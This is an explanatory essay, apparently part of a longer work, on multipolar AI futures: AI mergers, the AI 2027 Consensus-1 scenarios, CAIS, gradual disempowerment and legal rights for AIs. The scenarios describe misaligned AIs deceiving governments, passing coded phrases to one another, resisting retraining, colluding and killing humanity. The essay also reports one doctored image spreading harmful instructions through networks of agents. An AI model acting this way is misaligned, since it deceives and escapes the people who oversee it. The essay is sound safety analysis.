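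Dai's reply gives good reason to expect that good cooperators will exist eventually, but not that the first dangerous AIs will be among them. A fast takeoff might leave little time for competition to select good cooperators. A joint successor is a better answer to the question of punishment than any he gave in that exchange. An AI that has handed over its data centres has few resources left to escape with, and a successor that controls nearly all the world's chips can search the rest.

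### Laws and off switches

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai drew two conclusions about what merging would mean for people. One concerns Robin Hanson's hope that people could live comfortably on their investments in an age of advanced robots. Hanson compared that age to a foreign country in which to retire. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people, they would have a selfish reason to preserve those laws. Hanson therefore wanted to help present institutions survive into that age.

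Dai replied that AIs that had merged would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The laws that protected human property would then protect only humans, and the AI would lose nothing by dropping them. One of his readers made a similar point by citing the European powers, which fought each other constantly but still divided most of Africa between them. An African ruler who had relied on the treaties that Europeans used among themselves would have made a terrible mistake.

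Hanson's hope could still be reasonable for a while. If years pass before AIs can build a successor they trust, they will need contracts and courts until then, and people could use that time to become parties to whatever agreement follows. But his argument gives no reason to expect that people will be protected after the merger unless the successor's goal includes them.

Many safety researchers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people shut it down or change it. Dai also thought such an AI could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or that answered to different people. In the war example, B accepts 34 units instead of the 24 it expects from fighting. If B sees a 30 percent chance that A's owners will later rewrite the successor to ignore B's goal, the 34 units are worth only 23.8 to it, and it would rather fight. A could reassure B only by making sure that A's owners could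 never change the successor.

A company or country that kept its AIs under control might therefore lose to rivals whose AIs were free to join forces. If AIs can merge, this is a serious disadvantage of corrigibility. Owners might reduce it by negotiating too, and agreeing to give up control over one narrow matter in return for a share of the gains. They would have to understand exactly what they were giving up.

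### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* describes such a merger in detail. In both of its endings, an American and a Chinese AI secretly agree to design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which they present to their governments as the enforcer of a peace treaty.

In the *AI 2027* ending where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, two AIs are misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers did not intend. They are Agent-5, which was built to serve Agent-4, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2. During 2028, each persuades its own country's army that the other country is building terrifying new weapons. In 2029, the two AIs propose a way to end the arms race they have encouraged. America and China would replace them both with a new AI, Consensus-1, that wants both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. Inspectors watch as the two countries replace the AIs on their chips. *AI 2027* explains in its notes that Consensus-1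 really serves the AIs that designed it. With no rival left, it waits until 2030 to kill nearly everyone, because more time makes its success more certain.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its American overseers want. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers it a deal, perhaps by publishing text with coded phrases that only Safer-4 would notice. DeepCent-2 admits that it cares nothing for China and wants resources for its own research. The two AIs divide outer space more by calculation than by negotiation, and Safer-4 gets most of it because its side is stronger. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of space.

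They also plan how to enforce the deal. Consensus-1 must put the treaty above any later order and resist any attempt to retrain it. New chips will be able to run only Consensus-1, and both countries will install them at the same pace. The AIs don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wants to attack the other will first have to win a civil war at home.

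Safer-4 reports all this truthfully to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the peace treaty. The Americans could try to warn China by repeating the story under a lie detector. *AI 2027* points out that China would not trust a lie detector made by American AIs, and that DeepCent-2 could tamper with a Chinese one.

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development, and Agent-4 does not simply let OpenBrain shut it down. It allows Chinese hackers to steal a copy of it, then joins forces with the Chinese AI, Deep-1. The two AIs mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the Chinese company's work so that neither could seize power alone, but they do not build a successor at this stage. The partnership lasts only because neither could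 win by betraying the other.

Agent-4 later spreads to more than a dozen other countries. By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved Chinese AI, control many weapons but estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. They offer a deal to Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States.

| | *AI 2027*: Agent-4 stays in use | *AI 2027*: OpenBrain slows down | AI Futures Project's later scenario |
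|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs Consensus-1 | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4, loyal to its overseers, and the misaligned DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, loyal to the United States, and the misaligned Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| What each side gets | The two AIs get everything and people get nothing | Safer-4 and the Americans get most of space, DeepCent-2 gets the rest | Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and the United States and its allies get 25 percent and Earth |
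| What people believe they signed | A treaty enforced by an AI that wants both countries to flourish | A peace treaty, though the White House knows the real terms | An arms control treaty, though the top of the American government knows the real terms |
| What follows | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone | The Chinese government falls and an American-led world government takes over | An American-led world government takes over, but humanity loses three quarters of space |

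In the later scenario, the misaligned AIs get much more than an equal share of the gains from avoiding war. If war were worth 10 units out of 100 to them and nothing to humanity, splitting those gains equally would give them 55 units, but they get 75. The scenario attributes this to different attitudes to risk. Elara-3, like the people it represents, would much rather have a quarter of the universe for certain than gamble on getting all of it, and it wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause. Agent-4 and Deep-2 come closer to valuing resources in proportion to the amount they get, which makes them more willing to gamble, so they can threaten war more convincingly.

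Enforcement is also much harder in this version. The new chips take nearly a year to make, and in the meantime the countries shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, cut cables between the remaining chips, and watch everyone closely for hidden laboratories. The deal could collapse at any point. Even at the end, the AIs are only fairly sure they have given Consensus-1 the right goal.

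One reader of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* complained that it never explains what it means for an AI to own a quarter of space, or how control passes from companies to AIs. Another replied that ownership would mean roughly what it means now, with Consensus-1 using a robot police force to stop anyone from taking more than their share. This reader added that the AIs would gain control once they had enough military power on their side.

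These scenarios are weak evidence that rival AIs would choose this kind of merger, because the same group produced all of them. The later scenario's main author took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after trying two other endings that did not work. He could not tell whether this reflected something about the world or only his lack of imagination. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happened in the group's tabletop exercises.

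In the scenarios, people benefit from Consensus-1 only if one of the AIs that negotiated its design is loyal to them. China's leaders sign the same treaty as the Americans but lose their country, because the AI that checked the treaty for them had already betrayed them. Governments may be unable to avoid this kind of betrayal once they rely on AIs to tell them what a successor's code will do.

They could make an agreement earlier, while their own experts can still check it. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a newer scenario by Kokotajlo's group, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both obey. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after about a decade of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants all the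 major world powers to join such a deal, with companies in several countries moving slowly towards superintelligence. Inspectors would have to verify what people were doing with their chips, which is far easier than verifying the goals of a superintelligence designed by other superintelligences.

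## A world that stays divided among many AIs

If no AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and the AIs do not merge, power stays divided. There might be a handful of AIs, like the great powers of the nineteenth century, or billions, like the people and firms in an economy. They would trade, compete and threaten one another for a long time, and people would have to live among them.

### What could keep the AIs level

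Each further improvement in an AI tends to take more resources than the last. The error an LLM makes in predicting text falls only slowly as developers use more computing power to train it. If the error fell with the twentieth root of computing power, for example, halving it would take about a million times as much computing power. If AI research as a whole has returns like these, a self-improving AI's progress will slow and its rivals will catch up, as in the growth equation with a = 0.5. But prediction error is a poor measure of capability, since modest reductions in it have accompanied enormous gains in what LLMs can do. A self-improving AI might also be far ahead of its rivals by the time its progress levels off, and they would then have to survive until they caught up.

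Hardware limits how quickly an AI can improve. Yudkowsky imagined a takeoff lasting hours on processors that perform billions of steps a second. A present LLM needs a vast number of those steps for every word, so it writes at most a few thousand words a second, and training its successor may take three to six months. Building new chips and power stations takes even longer. If an AI's ability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes it only 1.4 times as able as its rival. If its ability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about 90 times as able. But training for months is only the present method. An AI might instead rewrite the software around its model in an afternoon, or learn while it works, as Byrnes expects brain-like AI to do.

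The leading developers were close together in late 2026, and a leader that is only months ahead has to turn its ability into control before its rivals catch up. Winning elections takes years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips probably does too. A cyberattack could be much faster. The leader might delete its rivals' models, or add small errors to their training code so that their next models came out worse and nobody knew why. A narrow gap protects the rivals only if they guard their computers well.

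A leader could still win slowly by growing a little faster than everyone else. In strategy games such as Civilization, a player with more land gets more people and more science, and uses them to take more land. This usually wins against computer opponents, but human opponents anticipate it and join forces. Suppose one AI has 30 percent of the world's power and seven others have 10 percent each. It can defeat any one of them, but not four together. If its power grows 2 percent a month faster than theirs, it needs about three and a half years to outweigh all seven combined. At 20 percent a month it needs less than five months, which leaves little time for AIs that don't trust each other to build an alliance.

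A balance of power on Earth might not extend to space. An AI that settled a distant region first would have a long time to prepare its defences, so latecomers might never dislodge it. If one AI could stop the others from launching spacecraft, it could end up with nearly everything without defeating them on Earth.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that even a successful singleton would break up. To govern the world it would need specialised parts, such as armies, industries and intelligence services, whose plans would compete for the same resources. With no outside enemy to hold them together, these parts would start to fight for independence. The essay adds that theorems by Gödel, Löb and others seem to prevent any reasoning system from fully predicting its own behaviour. But an AI can be united enough to rule without predicting itself fully, and copies that share a goal have less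 reason to fight each other than human ministries do. Even if a singleton did break up after a century, it would have had plenty of time to kill everyone.

### Services instead of agents

The AIs in a divided world need not have plans of their own. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a superintelligence made up of many AI services, each of which does one kind of task with limited resources and time. For example, a superb translation program might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. Improving the program would focus its effort on translation instead of giving it broader goals.

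Some services would develop other services. One program might search for better learning algorithms, another might design chips and a third might write tests, so AI could improve AI very quickly without any single system redesigning itself. Drexler argues that anyone able to build a self-improving agent could more easily build services that do the same work, and so would have little reason to want the agent. To support his own case, he also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. That goal could be to translate a page by noon, and seizing more computers would not help an AI achieve it.

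Competition might force people to let AIs make rapid decisions in markets and battles, but Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less there and an AI that could decide well could also suggest good options. He thinks AI services could build strong defences before anyone built a superintelligent agent, and that the agent would then be unable to take over. He accepts that the same services could help somebody build such an agent, or help criminals.

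AI companies have since taken a different path. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services") says that Drexler's report implied companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, and that it neglected foundation models, which are large general models adapted to many uses. The same model can now translate, write software and do research, so often only its instructions confine it to one service. Drexler also underestimated the demand for agents. A company may want a translation or a bridge design, but a person who simply wants more money may be happy to let an AI pursue it by any means, with hardly any supervision.

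Drexler was more accurate about how AI would improve AI. So far, AI has helped improve AI through companies' whole research process, which involves people and many separate programs. A model that answers customers does not rebuild itself. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends funding more specialised tools, such as a model that predicts the results of neuroscience experiments. It suggests such tools might be safe even if they later became agents, provided they were already part of a system of checks and balances.

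### One gamble or many allies

Security measures that stop a hostile AI from taking over also stop a well-meaning AI from disarming the hostile ones. So a divided world could be safer or more dangerous for people than one taken over by a single AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it would be safer. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI takes over, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good future. If a large population of AIs shares the world, about a tenth of them are aligned, and people can form coalitions with them and with other AIs, as small countries do with each other and with larger ones.

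The number of allies is predictable only if the AIs succeed or fail independently. If they all come from the same flawed method, they may all be misaligned. The table assumes that each method has a 10 percent chance of working and that all the AIs made by one method turn out alike.

| Population | Chance that at least one AI is aligned |
|---|---|
| One AI | 10 percent |
| 100 AIs made by one method | 10 percent |
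| 100 AIs made by four unrelated methods | 34 percent |
| 100 AIs, each made by a different, unrelated method | more than 99.9 percent |

The real world is probably closer to the second and third rows. Developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same text, and a few of them supply the models behind most AI agents. Most new AIs may be aligned if the field knows how to align them, and perhaps none will be if it doesn't. People might also miss a shared fault. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when similar AIs check each other's work and all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation.

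On average, a tenth of the AIs are aligned in every row. Independence only replaces a small chance that every AI is an ally with near certainty that a few are. That is better for people if a tenth of the world's power would get them most of what they need, which is plausible because they could live very well on a small share of an enormous economy. It is worse if the other nine tenths can overpower the allies.

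A divided world also gives people more chances to learn. If the first powerful AI has the wrong goals but cannot take over, its makers can study what went wrong before they build the next. Developers made today's LLMs fairly well behaved through years of trial and error, and researchers in 2015, who had never seen one, could hardly have worked out how. But this advantage disappears if a single hostile AI can do irreparable damage. Societies survive murderers and fraudsters because police can usually stop one criminal before he brings down everyone else, and a society of AIs would need defences at least as good.

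### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Even AIs that serve their own users faithfully can do harm together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete.

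Their driving experiment is an example of miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for ambulances and fire engines, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. A second model, GPT-4 Vision, described traffic scenes to the two copies, and each then chose what to do. The specially trained pair failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

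The two drivers had no chance to agree on a rule. Hammond and colleagues expect such miscoordination to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these arise from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may make them worse. One of their examples is a test of 15 language models that had to share a lake's fish, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs. German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms widely in 2017, provide an example of collusion. Profit margins rose by 9 percent where stations had competitors, and by 28 percent where there were exactly two stations, apparently because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

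War would be the worst kind of conflict, and a war between AIs could kill people even if none of the AIs were hostile to them. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI agents governed eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. Those models were far weaker than the ones of late 2026, and a superintelligence would presumably understand better what it would lose in a war. But Fearon's causes of war can apply to intelligent actors too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if long wars between AIs were likely, people might be safer taking the risk of a single AI.

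Connections between AIs create a further danger. Researchers found in simulations that one doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents as they exchanged messages. The number of steps this took rose only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled at every step, it would pass a million after twenty steps.

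### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of the world without any AI seizing it. Andrew Critch tells several stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one, companies buy software that makes better decisions than their managers do. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all firms automate. The automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing can do business faster with each other than with people, and eventually they need nothing from anyone else.

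For years, this "production web" sells people excellent goods very cheaply, so nobody can persuade a court that it is doing harm. Countries that regulate it strictly lose business to countries that don't. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

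Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the automated firms, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition could similarly keep automation going whichever company or country dropped out, so making one AI safe or shutting one company down would not stop it.

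But an automated company that served its shareholders would be just as efficient, and its owners would not want it to use up the air they breathe. Competition alone therefore does not explain the outcome. In Critch's version, the companies' real goals are opaque products of their training, so the AIs are misaligned from the start. Even loyal AIs might ruin the atmosphere if each company gained by polluting and none could make the others stop. But people have sometimes solved such problems by treaty, and loyal AIs could help them negotiate.

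Over a long time, competition might also favour AIs that care less about people. Suppose two AIs start at the same size. One reinvests everything and doubles in size every year, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on human welfare and so grows by 90 percent a year. After ten years the first is 1.7 times as large as the second, and after fifty years it is 13 times as large. The second AI could avoid falling behind by reinvesting everything now and helping people later, as long as people could wait. Or all the AIs could agree to a tax that paid for human welfare, but somebody would have to enforce it.

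Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a more general version of the argument, in which AIs need not seek power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work, workers lose most of that income and the ability to strike. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes their wages. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on changing laws and opinions in their favour.

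Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people's share of it fell to 2 percent, they would be twice as rich as before but would have little influence over the economy. This would be relative disempowerment. But the amount of land would not have grown. If its price rose a hundredfold too, people with twice their old income could afford only a fiftieth as much of it as before. They might then be unable to pay for food, which would be absolute disempowerment.

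The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out resistance that would hold it back. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off mass movements and political upheaval before the technology arrives, and these could slow its spread or reverse it.

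Jedlička is right that a public that saw its income and influence disappearing would be unlikely to do nothing for decades. But people can resist most effectively while employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken this leverage. A revolt early in automation might therefore succeed where a later one would fail, but people might see little reason to start early if the takeoff were smooth and life kept getting more comfortable.

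### Dangerous knowledge in many hands

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that a world where many people can use many AIs would be dangerous even if no AI ever escaped human control. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists. His candidates include an engineered virus and "mirror" bacteria built from mirror images of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. A superintelligence could find in a few years what people might have taken centuries to discover, or never discovered at all.

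Some people would use such a recipe. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. One historian writes that police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because it was not very competent, and Nielsen fears that AI would make such groups more competent. If 10,000 groups had the means to destroy humanity, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would do it within a year.

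Aligning individual AIs does not solve this problem, because someone can build or buy one without the usual restrictions. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Armies and some researchers will also want AIs that answer every question. Nielsen thinks alignment research may add to the danger, since it helps companies build more capable systems sooner.

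Nielsen says the best reply is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose. They can screen orders for genetic material, watch violent groups and use AI to improve their defences, much as Buterin suggests. Nielsen expects this to work for a while but doubts that it will keep working if new weapons arrive faster than governments can respond. A singleton would have an advantage here, because it could keep the recipe for a deadly weapon secret or control the equipment needed to make it everywhere. In a divided world, every major power would have to agree on the controls and enforce them.

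### Living under a shared law

Hanson is more hopeful about people's chances among many powerful AIs. In *Prefer Law to Values* he argues that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether they obey the law. As long as robots are about as capable as humans, he thinks people should judge them as a sensible country judges immigrants, and welcome able ones that keep the peace. He thinks robots' wants don't matter much if they mainly satisfy them through trade. He compares a later time, when people have little left to sell, to retiring abroad.

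A safe retirement of this kind requires that the AIs still need laws among themselves, which they would not if they merged. It also requires that no AI be strong enough to ignore the laws, that the same rules protect humans and AIs, and that people own enough to live on when their work loses its value. One reader of Hanson's essay said such laws would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power. Another asked why people who could build robots that obey the law would not also give them other good values.

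*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that Hanson is right about indexical values, such as each person's wish for his own pleasure, because a trading partner's tastes are mostly his own affair. But AI safety researchers hope for an AI that wants people to have what they want. In principle, such an AI would be worth far more than trade, just as a world economy that wanted above all to please you would be worth more than one that only sold you things. Hanson's plan is a fallback in case nobody can build such an AI. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. He thinks enforcing such contracts would be easier and safer than proving that every future AI will have good values. A commenter there doubted that the contracts would last, arguing that property itself is only a convention.

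Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that under present law, people and AIs are likely to be caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disabling or destroying the other, although the conflict would be very damaging. An AI with these rights would have something to lose by fighting and could gain from continued trade. Companies already have these private rights, and the proposal does not depend on AIs being conscious or deserving them.

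The incentive to trade would weaken as AIs improved. Suppose an AI could gain 30 units by destroying humanity, or 5 units a year by trading with people. Trade would be worth more after six years. If human work lost most of its value and trade brought in only half a unit a year, it would take sixty years to match the gain from destroying humanity. Property rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth, which could speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

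At that stage, people's safety would depend on whether other AIs punished an AI that robbed humans. The other AIs would have a selfish reason to do so only if an attack on human property also threatened their own. People would therefore be safer owning shares in the same companies as the AIs than living on a separate pension. The AIs could cancel the pension at no risk to themselves, but a rule that protects a company's shareholders protects all of them.
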